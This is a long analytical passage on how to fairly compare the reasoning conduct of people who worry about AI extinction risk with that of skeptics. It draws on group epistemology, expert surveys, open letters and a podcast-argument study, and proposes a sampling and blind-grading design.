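So far, Ines has used famous people as samples of their camps, and an unusual person makes a poor sample. But a leader's conduct can count against a camp even if nobody else in it behaves that way. Suppose a company's director publishes false accounts. Her accountants would never do this themselves, but they know about it and say nothing when they could object. An outsider can fairly think less of the accountants for keeping quiet.

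Applied to a camp, the argument has four premises:

1. Members defer to the leader, or let the leader speak for them.
2. They know how the leader behaves.
3. They could correct it.
4. They don't.

If all four are true, it doesn't matter that the leader is atypical, because the conclusion is about how the members respond. But tolerating an overconfident speaker is usually a lesser fault than being one, so Ines shouldn't simply give the members the leader's grade.

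### Testing the premises

A member defers to a leader if her opinion would change whenever the leader's did, so she can agree without deferring. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at at least 10%. Alexander concludes that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. That makes it less likely that the academics are deferring to executives, though both groups could have taken the idea from the same few writers.

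Members may also know less about a leader than outsiders assume. A professor who worries about extinction may never have read Yudkowsky. But ignorance is a poor excuse for someone who cites a leader's estimate as a reason to worry, because she should have found out how the leader arrived at it.

Most members can publish an objection, but few can make a leader retract anything, and some would lose a lot by trying. According to *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026), Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months before his equity vested. An employee usually risks less by objecting than by resigning, but one who can't tell what they would lose may keep quiet without agreeing with the leader.

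The premise that members stayed silent is the hardest for an outsider to check, because replies to a famous person usually get less attention than what that person said. Suppose Ines starts at even odds that members have objected to something a leader did, and would have a 20% chance of hearing about any objection in the news. Having heard nothing, she should still think it 44% likely that someone objected. She then searches the places where members argue with each other, which gives her a 90% chance of finding any objection there is. If she finds none, the probability drops to about 7%.

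### What a group can believe and what it can say

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey's work helps explain why deferring to a leader and authorizing one have different consequences. Her book *The Epistemology of Groups* begins with the claim that the tobacco company Philip Morris lied about the safety of cigarettes. To lie is to state something one believes to be false, so if Philip Morris lied, groups can have beliefs.

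On summative views, a group's belief or justification is the sum of its members'. For example, a group is justified in believing something if most of its members are. On non-summative views, the belief belongs to the group itself, and the members may not share it. Suppose three workers will give up some pay for safety equipment only if the danger is serious, the equipment would work, and the cost is bearable. Each worker accepts a different two of these claims, so each claim has a majority of two to one. If the group votes on the claims separately, it will conclude that the sacrifice is worthwhile, although none of its members thinks so.

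On a different non-summative view, a group believes whatever its members jointly agree to accept. Lackey objects that this would let groups escape the charge of lying too easily. If the board of Philip Morris had agreed to accept that cigarettes were safe, the company's statements would have matched its official belief.

Her own account is in between. A group believes something if a significant percentage of its operative members (roughly, those with a say in its decisions) believe it and their reasons are not substantively incoherent when combined.

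She treats speech differently, because people can authorize someone to speak for them but not to believe or know something for them. On her view, a group can therefore assert something that no member asserts, and can lie when no member lies. If proponents had appointed a spokesman who exaggerated, they would have to answer for the exaggeration, but it would not follow that they believed it. By contrast, people who defer to a leader may never have let the leader speak for them, but the beliefs they copied are now their own, and so is the decision to take those beliefs on trust.

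Lackey's account also covers members who avoid evidence. As Brown explains in *Lackey on group justified belief and evidence*, it requires a group's belief to be supported by the evidence its members should have had, as well as the evidence they did have. Silva (2017), in *Justified Group Belief Is Evidentially Responsible Group Belief*, collects objections to the details of Lackey's account and proposes an alternative that also requires a group to be responsible about evidence.

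### Can a loose camp be responsible?

Unlike Philip Morris, proponents and skeptics of AI risk have no board or official spokespeople, and nobody can admit or expel a member, so it's unclear who their operative members would be. But philosophers don't restrict the study of group epistemic behavior to organizations. *Epistemology of collectives introduction* describes essays on informal groups and religious communities as well as institutions.

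Skeptics would have trouble meeting Lackey's condition about reasons even if someone could list the operative members. In one of her examples, a university department agrees unanimously on whom to hire. Half the members think the candidate is the best available, while the other half think the candidate is the worst and want to ruin the department. Lackey denies that the department as a whole has a belief here, since good news about the candidate's research would please one half and alarm the other. Among skeptics, some ethics scholars dismiss the risk of extinction because they think companies exaggerate what AI can do, while accelerationists dismiss it because they expect AI to be immensely powerful and good for us. News of a breakthrough would embarrass the scholars but encourage the accelerationists.

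The philosopher who reviewed the book for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* suspects that this reasoning would leave very few groups with any shared beliefs. A group of security advisers might all think a country is stable, some because of its economy and others because of its politics. Their reasons don't conflict, but if the economy worsened, it would be just as unclear what happened to the group's belief. The same reasoning would then deny that the advisers had a shared belief in the first place.

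People without an organization can still be at fault. If twenty strangers on a beach watch a swimmer drown when they could have formed a human chain, each of them did something wrong. Members of AI camps can organize, since they have collected tens of thousands of signatures for open letters. But the fault on the beach belongs only to the people who were there and could have helped. Likewise, the argument from silence can count against members who deferred to the leader, knew about the conduct and said nothing, but not against everyone who shares their opinion about AI.

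A statement like "OpenAI misled the public" can be true of a company or research institute itself, but anyone who writes "proponents misled the public" needs to say how many proponents did so or name some of them.

### When careful members repair careless arguments

A camp's careful members sometimes replace a leader's bad argument with a better one, a habit called "sanewashing". The online writer InverseFlorida coined the word to describe defenders of the slogan "defund the police". In InverseFlorida's account, people pick up a position from friends and assume there is a solid consensus behind it. When an outsider shows that the usual arguments fail, they reply that nobody really means that, and offer a milder version.

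Some people think this habit is a reason to suspect the belief. The careless members reached their conclusion by arguments that even their allies won't defend. If the conclusion is still true, they were remarkably lucky, and a believer ought to be able to explain that luck. The careful members may also have started from the conclusion and looked for arguments that fit. Someone with these suspicions has a legitimate reason to study the weak arguments, and a complaint about weak men would only distract from that.

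The obvious objection is that most true beliefs have many poor defenders too. Some people who accept evolution think that individual animals evolve during their lifetimes. Their belief in evolution still came, perhaps through several other people, from biologists who had good evidence, so they aren't right by luck. Only the explanation got garbled on the way. Suppose that 95% of popular false beliefs and 90% of popular true ones have many poor defenders. If a popular belief had a 50% chance of being false, finding that it has many poor defenders would raise that chance to only about 51%.

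Ines should ask where the belief came from. If the careful argument is older than the slogan, the slogan is probably a distorted version of it. If the slogan is older, she can check whether the conclusion became weaker when the argument did. If Garfinkel is right that many researchers stopped assuming sudden progress in their arguments but stayed worried about AI, that looks a little like sanewashing, although his own estimate of the risk is far below Yudkowsky's. A worse case is a skeptic who once said that language models would never do serious mathematics and now says, just as confidently, that mathematics was never the point.

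### Accelerationists and AI ethics scholars

*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes social media accounts that accuse people who warn about AI of running a paid influence campaign, for instance to promote left-wing or "globalist" agendas. According to Johnston, industry insiders and political groups who want AI left unregulated have helped spread these claims. Johnston opposes the backlash, so Ines should check the examples, but suppose the description is accurate.

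She learns almost nothing about ethics scholars from it. They don't defer to people who want AI unregulated and never asked those people to speak for skeptics in general. Many of the scholars oppose the same companies. The argument's first premise is false, so it doesn't matter what the scholars knew or whether they posted a rebuttal.

The two strata do share some arguments, such as the charge that executives warn of extinction for commercial reasons. Alexander replies, among other things, that the executives gave the same warnings before they had AI companies. An ethics scholar who keeps making the charge without answering this reply deserves a lower grade for her own conduct, whether or not any accelerationist agrees with her.

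### Company heads and safety researchers

The argument is stronger inside a company. The chief executive of Anthropic or OpenAI has the authority to speak for the company, and employees see how it behaves and their work helps it succeed.

Bengio (2026) made a similar argument to them on October 8 in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He wrote that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had often spoken about the risk but had not done enough to address it. He rejected the defense that each company must win the race because only it can be trusted with the technology. He said he wasn't judging people who stayed, and that some had real reasons to, such as access to information and resources the public lacks. He admitted that he had once played down his colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm.

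Bengio is the clearest counterexample to the idea that proponents generally excuse company heads, but there are others. Coxon accused both of his former employers of "playing with our lives", according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety. Benton was about to join METR, an organization that evaluates how safe the companies' systems are.

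A follower can also stay and speak out. Evan Hubinger still worked at Anthropic when he publicly confirmed that Coxon was right about how worried the staff were. Antonin quotes him as saying that the company was trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Under the argument, a follower should do exactly this if the leader's fault is making the public too confident.

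But Bengio's main complaint is about what the companies do. An executive can describe the danger honestly and build the technology anyway, which may be reckless but doesn't involve mishandling evidence. Ines is grading epistemic conduct, so she should ask whether employees correct false or misleading statements. Whether they should resign is a separate question. By that standard, the argument counts most against an employee who knows that the company has misled people, could safely say so, and doesn't. She will rarely be able to identify such employees from outside the company.

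Proponents disagree openly about resigning. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) opposes what he calls "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the view that safety-minded employees and companies must stop regardless of what their rivals do. If no global pause happens, he wants the companies that take safety most seriously to be ahead, so that they can use their lead to do research before anyone releases a superintelligence.

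Alexander is one of the most admired writers among proponents, so their response to him was a fair test of whether they defer. Two days later, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, called many of Alexander's claims and arguments poor by his own standards. The day after that, Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, accused Alexander of attacking a straw man and ignoring the stronger plan, in which a company pauses but resumes if nobody follows. At the end of November, Vitalik Buterin wrote in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Alexander had been one of his top five heroes since his teens, and then argued against him in six parts.

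Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, also disagreed strongly with Alexander, but worried about the number of critics and didn't want to win through the volume of criticism. The criticism is also less impressive because proponents were already divided about resigning, so each critic had allies. To learn whether proponents correct each other when it is uncomfortable, Ines would need to see how they respond to a bad argument for something nearly all of them believe.

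### Yudkowsky and Christiano

*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, comes close to this. In June 2022, Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, and Christiano soon replied with 19 points of agreement and 27 of disagreement. Christiano agreed that powerful AI systems had a good chance of "deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity", so he was criticizing an ally's argument for a conclusion they largely shared.

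Much of Christiano's reply is about Yudkowsky's conduct. He wrote that Yudkowsky raises many good considerations but makes confident assertions far stronger than his arguments support. For example, he said Yudkowsky often slides between two claims, that people must align the first dangerously powerful system correctly on the first try, and that they can learn nothing useful from experiments before then. Christiano accepted the first claim and rejected the second. He also said that Yudkowsky's list doesn't engage with the most serious proposals for solving the problem, and that Yudkowsky's predictions concern such distant events that nobody can assess his record. Christiano offered to make competing predictions on any questions Yudkowsky chose. He saw no particular reason to defer to Yudkowsky "at all" on what a successful plan looks like.

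Christiano therefore thinks the premises about deference and silence are both false. Several researchers who commented agreed with him. One wrote that Yudkowsky was not doing the kind of reasoning that could justify his confidence, and another accepted almost every point on the list.

A third commenter is more useful to someone defending the argument from silence. When Yudkowsky's post appeared, he wrote a list of disagreements that overlapped heavily with Christiano's, but he kept it private. "Why privately?!" Yudkowsky replied, and asked whether people were afraid to disagree until Christiano had done so. If they were, an outsider reading the forum a week earlier would have mistaken their caution for agreement. That reflects somewhat badly on the people who waited, though fear was not the only possible motive. Another commenter was holding back a document because most early readers had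 misunderstood it. Yudkowsky's reply also counts in his favor, because he was asking for more public criticism of himself.

Christiano's post doesn't excuse proponents who never read it and keep repeating Yudkowsky's estimate because it is his. The premise about deference is true of them, and after 2022 they could easily have found a detailed rebuttal from someone on their own side.

### What a signature authorizes

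Most members of a camp never say who may speak for them, but people who sign a joint statement accept that it represents them, at least on what it covers. Organizers of the 2023 statement on extinction risk confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, so nobody should have been listed by accident.

The statement is a single 22-word sentence that calls the risk of extinction from AI a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Columbia Journalism Review explains that it was so short because the signers didn't necessarily agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it. Fast Company's *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI* quotes a signer who thought the sentence would sound true even to someone who thinks the problem is more or less under control.

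At least one signer, the security expert Bruce Schneier, did not accept the word "extinction". Two days after the statement appeared, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI could cause human extinction. He had read the sentence as a comparison, and he thought AI belonged in the same category as pandemics and nuclear war, which were serious but no cause for panic. The headlines surprised him, and he concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements.

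The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* is more demanding. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. The statement has more than 71,000 signatures, but its preamble lists several worries besides extinction, including unemployment and lost freedoms, so someone could sign without being a proponent in Ines's sense. The statement also doesn't specify who would enforce the ban. Dean Ball, a critic, objected that any real version would be much less pleasant to sign and might require a global body with unchecked power. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed, accepted that it was "not an actual detailed policy proposal". Both remarks appear in Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

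People who sign a statement endorse its text, but they don't vouch for the other signers. Altman and Bengio both signed the 2023 statement, and the signers of the 2025 statement include Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon. Anderson treats the company an expert keeps as evidence about that expert, but signing the same statement as thousands of strangers hardly counts as keeping company with them.

People who never signed a letter are even less responsible for it. Mowshowitz, who declined to sign the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, complains that critics have used it for years to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI. He says most of the people they mock never wanted that pause.

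People who sign a more specific text commit themselves to more. Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, reports on an October letter that asks for such a regulator and for AI breaches to be made public. If someone who signed that letter later opposed every international regulator on principle, Ines could fairly ask them for an explanation, but she could not ask that of someone who had signed only the sentence from 2023.

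## Designs for a fairer comparison

Ines could avoid many of the errors described so far by settling her rules before she looks at anyone's conduct. Each of the eight steps below takes time, and most also narrow what she can conclude.

| Step | Error it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the question | Comparing one camp's best member with the other's most famous | One study answers one question |
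| 2. Define the camps by stated beliefs | Sorting people by their friends, employers or manners | Many people have never stated a clear view |
| 3. List the strata | Judging a varied camp by one part of it | Nobody knows how big each stratum is |
| 4. Use one selection rule for both camps | Comparing one side's celebrities with the other's scholars | Someone has to build a list that covers both |
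| 5. Match people by role | Blaming a camp for the habits of a profession | The sample no longer mirrors either camp |
| 6. Sample statements by rule | Picking someone's worst remarks, or their best | Hours of searching |
| 7. Hide names from graders | Marking down people the grader dislikes | Editing, and graders can still guess |
| 8. Report the spread and the average | Treating a small average gap as true of everyone | A less quotable result |

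Ines has to write the question down early because otherwise she can change it to suit what she finds. If she set out to study typical members and the skeptics did badly, she might decide that she had really meant to study each camp's best thinkers. Publishing her rules in advance would let other people check whether she followed them.

To define the camps, she could count people as proponents if they put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, at 5% or more, and as skeptics if they put it lower. She would have to ask those who have never given a figure, and report how many didn't answer. Any cutoff separates people who nearly agree, so she should repeat the comparison at 2% and 10%, and say so if a different camp comes out ahead.

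The study of climate contrarians chose one side from conference programs and the other from citation rankings, which shows why both camps need the same selection rule. But a single rule can still favor one side, as counting journal citations would, so drawing names at random from a broad directory is safer.

Matching by role means comparing scientists with scientists and executives with executives. Executives have to please investors and have little time to answer critics at length, whatever they think about extinction risk. If one camp's sample has four executives and the other's has none, Ines could easily mistake the effects of the job for a difference between the camps.

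Matching can also hide a real difference. In an invented example, executives score 3 and scientists score 7 in both camps, but executives make up 40% of one camp and 10% of the other. A comparison matched by role finds no gap, although the camps' averages are 5.4 and 6.6. The matched result is more useful for judging whether a belief goes with bad habits, and the averages are more useful for deciding how far to trust a randomly chosen member.

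Hiding names works best for obscure people. A grader who follows the dispute might recognize Yudkowsky within a paragraph, and most statements reveal which side the speaker is on. Ines can ask graders to guess who made each statement, then check whether the result changes when she includes only the statements they guessed wrong. She could also have a language model rewrite everything in a neutral style, but the rewriting might fix a bad argument or damage a good one.

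Reporting the spread of grades within each camp matters even when the gap between the averages is real. Suppose the average proponent scores half a standard deviation above the average skeptic, and grades in both camps follow a bell curve of the same width. A randomly chosen proponent would outscore a randomly chosen skeptic only 64% of the time.

### Surveys of people who are not spokespeople

Surveys can reach people whom reporters never call. They can't replace grading, because they measure belief, not conduct. But a survey that records both a person's job and their estimate of the risk can show how large each stratum is, which Ines needs to know to weight her grades.

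The best-known survey dates from October 2023, when AI Impacts, a research organization, emailed 20,066 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. About 8% of the emails failed, and 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. The results appeared in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Participants saw one of three questions about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". One asked about the effects of future AI advances, another about humans' inability to control AI, and the third set a limit of 100 years. The 1,321 answers to the first question had a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

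Several researchers criticized the survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them assumed a doomer's perspective, and some required respondents to suppose that a machine able to beat humans at every task would eventually exist. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from funders linked to effective altruism.

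Katja Grace, who led the research, answered that at least one survey should find out whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. On the charge of bias, she said she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people think. Her first answer is a good reason to ask about extinction, but it doesn't show that she chose the right wording.

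The same survey provides some evidence about the effect of wording. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that 2,704 people divided their probability among five long-run effects of machines that surpass humans, from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9%, compared with 16.2% on the separate extinction question, though both medians were 5%. Dietterich may therefore be right that asking specifically about extinction raises people's estimates. However, the question with the lower mean assumed that such machines would exist, so that assumption doesn't explain the higher mean. The extinction question also mentioned disempowerment, which some people may not have counted as extremely bad.

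The low response rate is harder to assess. AI Impacts' *FAQ* compares the 15% favorably with the 4% of another large survey of AI researchers, but that comparison gives no information about the people who didn't reply. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, in the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found that most groups responded at similar rates. They could check this only for traits they could look up, which didn't include nonrespondents' views on extinction.

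Half of the respondents put the risk at 5% or more. People with that opinion made up a third of the researchers AI Impacts contacted if they were twice as likely as everyone else to respond, and two thirds if they were half as likely, so a proponent and a skeptic could each cite the survey and claim a majority.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) because she seldom answers emails from strangers who want her to do work. She suspected that junior people were more likely to respond, and the survey's response data give some support for this. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted, which implies that about 10% of them responded. This difference in response rates doesn't show that senior researchers would have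 given different answers.

Mitchell also complained that AI Impacts had expanded its survey from two publication venues to six but still left out FAccT and AIES, the leading conferences on AI ethics. This complaint matters more to Ines because it means she can't use the survey to learn how many skeptics are ethics scholars. The survey also leaves out forum theorists and executives who don't publish at conferences. Field's survey, which mostly reached authors from one machine learning conference, has similar gaps.

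A self-selected sample can be much further from the field's opinion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard University event, asked an adapted version of the extinction question beforehand, gave a mean answer of 50.5%, about three times that of the researchers in 2023. Self-selection was probably not the only cause, since the wording was slightly different, people chose from ranges instead of typing a number, and AI had advanced in the meantime. Still, judging AI researchers by the people who attend talks about extinction would be badly misleading.

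### A standing panel and a staff poll

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the same panel, which includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, as well as "superforecasters", who earned the title by forecasting accurately, mostly about world politics. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panelists will agree that AGI exists. The definition required a commercial system that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. If panelists do come to agree, the median expert expected that agreement in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

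Ines can't sort anyone into camps by these dates, because an accelerationist and a proponent may both expect AGI soon. But she could still use the panel, because it includes people selected for accuracy, which is closer to Goldman's track records than fame is, and because some of its forecasts can be checked quickly. In the spring, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human 3.4 hours. One model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes by May 8, so the forecast was probably too low.

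The panel also shows who changes their mind. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's effect on society by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, and experts raised theirs by 0.20. Changing an estimate isn't good conduct in itself, so a grader would need to know the reasons. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers to the first three surveys, so those reasons may be available.

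If the institute let graders read these explanations without names, Ines would have statements from people who answered the same questions, with time to think and no host or editor. But they might write differently in public. She would also need enough questions about catastrophe to sort them into camps.

The Forecasting Research Institute has corrected a mistake of its own. In the comments on its post *Introducing LEAP*, a reader thanked it for revising the post and its first report after a complaint about how it had framed a question. Another writer, titotal, had discussed the error with the institute and published a full explanation. This is the kind of evidence about conduct that Ines wants, but it concerns the people who run the survey, not the experts who answer it.

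Company staff are hard for outsiders to reach, so a poll by their employer is useful despite its obvious weaknesses. In August 2026, Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 1,334 of its staff and 10,980 US adults. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff and 39% of the adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

The two polls used different methods. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the public could answer "don't know", but the staff could only skip a question. Between 12% and 21% of the public chose "don't know", depending on the question, and the analysis left them out. Counting them as not expecting a discovery would have lowered the 39% to between 31% and 34%. The public sample came from an online panel that people choose to join, and the staff may have answered with their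 employer in mind.

Another result suggests that Ines shouldn't take the gap as a sign that either the staff or the public reason badly. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The groups seem to have reasoned similarly about jobs but started from very different expectations of what AI will be able to do. The poll was about abilities and work, so it doesn't show how many of the staff are proponents.

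None of these surveys gives Ines a full set of weights, but she can use ranges instead. If she thinks ethics scholars make up between 10% and 40% of skeptics, she should calculate the skeptics' average at both ends. Changing the weights reversed the verdict in the invented four-stratum example, so a lead that holds across the whole range is much more reliable than one that appears only at a convenient figure.

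### What the podcast study adds

Surveys seldom record how people argue, but Koçak and colleagues did in their study of Lex Fridman's podcast. Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately broke down each guest's views into conclusions and supporting premises, and a third, GPT-4.1, resolved the differences. The models also labeled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgment. They identified 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, of which 209 were about existential risk, including 16 neutral ones.

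Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments. They accepted 196 without reservation and found nothing invented. However, they compared the arguments with summaries the models had written, not with the transcripts, so they could have missed mistakes in the summaries.

The method can compare people who never debated each other. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy appeared in separate episodes, and the models found seven conflicts between their arguments. Four of those would disappear if the two men agreed on whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. The other two questions dividing them are whether well-behaved AIs could make a disaster recoverable and whether the history of countermeasures is any guide when there is no second chance.

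Ines could use a list like this to decide which objections each speaker should answer. She can check whether LeCun has replied to the point about second chances without knowing whether he is right about countermeasures. The list would also help her notice when a speaker is avoiding the main dispute. In the average pair of conflicting arguments about existential risk, causal claims and forecasts accounted for about two thirds of the basic disagreements, and current facts for only 19%. A speaker who only describes what today's models can or can't do is probably not answering the other side.

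Across the whole collection, which covers many topics besides extinction, pessimistic conclusions rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones, averaging 5.85 against 5.47. Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists may have felt they had to argue at greater length. Extra premises can make an argument stronger or weaker, though a proponent might see them as a sign of care. LeCun reaches his conclusion by three separate routes, so one could fail without affecting the others. But if an argument needs every premise to be true, each added premise is another way for it to fail. Koçak and colleagues do not assess whether the arguments are sound.

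Two features of the method make it unsuitable for grading conduct directly. The summaries leave out Fridman's side of the conversation, so readers can't tell whether a guest answered his question or dodged it. The models also added at least one unstated premise to about three quarters of the conclusions, on the assumption that each speaker meant to be coherent. This is sensible when mapping a debate, but in a study of conduct it would make nearly everyone's arguments look stronger than they were.

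The sample also depends on whom one host invited. Fridman interviews guests from both camps for two or three hours each, which is fairer than comparing a television clip with an essay. But he has no published rule for choosing guests. Guests from industry were less likely to be pessimistic than academics, so comparing all the optimists with all the pessimists partly compares professions. Pessimistic conclusions also became somewhat more common in later episodes, perhaps because guests' opinions changed or because Fridman invited different people.

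A fairer comparison would be between guests in the same profession and would count each speaker once. Otherwise, a guest who reaches ten conclusions would count ten times as much as a guest who reaches one. Even then, the results would describe only people whom Fridman wanted to interview and who accepted.

### A design for 24 people

Ines wants to know how ordinary members of each camp who speak publicly about AI risk treat objections, and whether the most prominent members treat them differently. With a few helpers, she could apply all eight steps to 12 proponents and 12 skeptics, three from each camp in each of four roles.

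| Role | Where the names come from | Proponents likely to appear | Skeptics likely to appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | University authors at the main AI conferences, including FAccT and AIES | Worried scientists | Deep learning critics, ethics scholars |
| Company researchers | Authors at the same conferences who work for a company | Safety staff | Skeptical lab insiders |
| Executives and investors | Heads of the 50 best-funded AI companies and of the 50 largest funds that invest in AI | Company heads | Accelerationists |
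| Nonprofit staff and independent writers | Staff pages of nonprofits that publish on AI, and authors of AI newsletters and forum posts | Forum theorists | Ethics scholars at institutes such as DAIR, newsletter critics |

In each role, Ines counts everyone's news mentions over the past year. She picks the most mentioned proponent and the most mentioned skeptic, then puts the remaining names in random order and goes down the list until she has two more people from each camp. She assigns people to camps by the 5% rule, writes to anyone who has not given a figure, and skips those who don't reply or who have said nothing in public about the risk. She records how many people she skipped and why.

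This gives her eight prominent people and 16 others. For each person, she finds every article, post, talk or interview from the past two years that discusses catastrophic risk for at least 300 words, and draws four at random. She should not limit the search to statements that answer an objection, because that would leave out people who ignore objections.

Before anyone reads the 96 statements, a proponent and a skeptic together write a list of the five best objections to each camp. This relieves Ines of a technical judgment she can't make herself. A statement then gets one point for each of the following:

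- it addresses at least one objection on the list;
- it describes that objection in terms the other side would accept;
- it gives a reason that someone could check;
- it admits a doubt, a limit or an earlier mistake.

A proponent, a skeptic and an undecided grader each score every statement with the names removed. If the proponent and the skeptic favor their own sides by the same amount, their biases cancel out in the average. If not, Ines can at least see from the difference between their scores that there is a problem. At 15 minutes per statement, grading takes 72 hours in total, and the searching could take another 72.

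Ines should publish all 24 people's scores as well as the averages, and show each role separately. She should keep the prominent people out of the estimate for ordinary members, which leaves eight people per camp. With so few, the margin of error on the gap between the camps is about one standard deviation in either direction, so she could detect only a large difference. Halving the margin would take about four times as many people. Her comparison of prominent people with the rest would be almost as imprecise, but it would be the first such estimate in the AI dispute.

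Some of the matches are also poor. A staff member at DAIR and a forum theorist may both work for small nonprofits but write for very different readers. If no executive in the frame is a skeptic by the 5% rule, Ines should leave the places for skeptical executives empty and drop executives from the comparison. Filling those places with whichever skeptics she can find would bring back the error that matching is meant to prevent.

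### If you have an hour

Most readers will never do any of this but may still want some idea of how the two sides behave. A reader with an hour can follow the most important rules and study fewer people.

She spends the first five minutes writing down a narrow question, such as whether these speakers answer the objections put to them. She takes ten minutes to choose four people with the same job, two from each camp, from a single source that interviewed them all in the same format. She could use Fridman's podcast and choose the two academics from each camp who appeared most recently. She then spends ten minutes on each person, finding the first place where the interviewer challenges their view of the risk and noting whether they answer the challenge, change the subject or repeat the original claim. She spends the last five minutes writing down the result, including the four names.

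She can conclude only that certain people answered a challenge better than others in these interviews. If half the members of each camp would answer properly, comparing two random people from each would still put one camp ahead 62.5% of the time. In one comparison out of eight, both people from one camp would answer properly and both from the other would fail.

However, an hour is enough to refute a sweeping claim. One clear counterexample disproves the claim that skeptics never engage with the argument, or that proponents never admit uncertainty.
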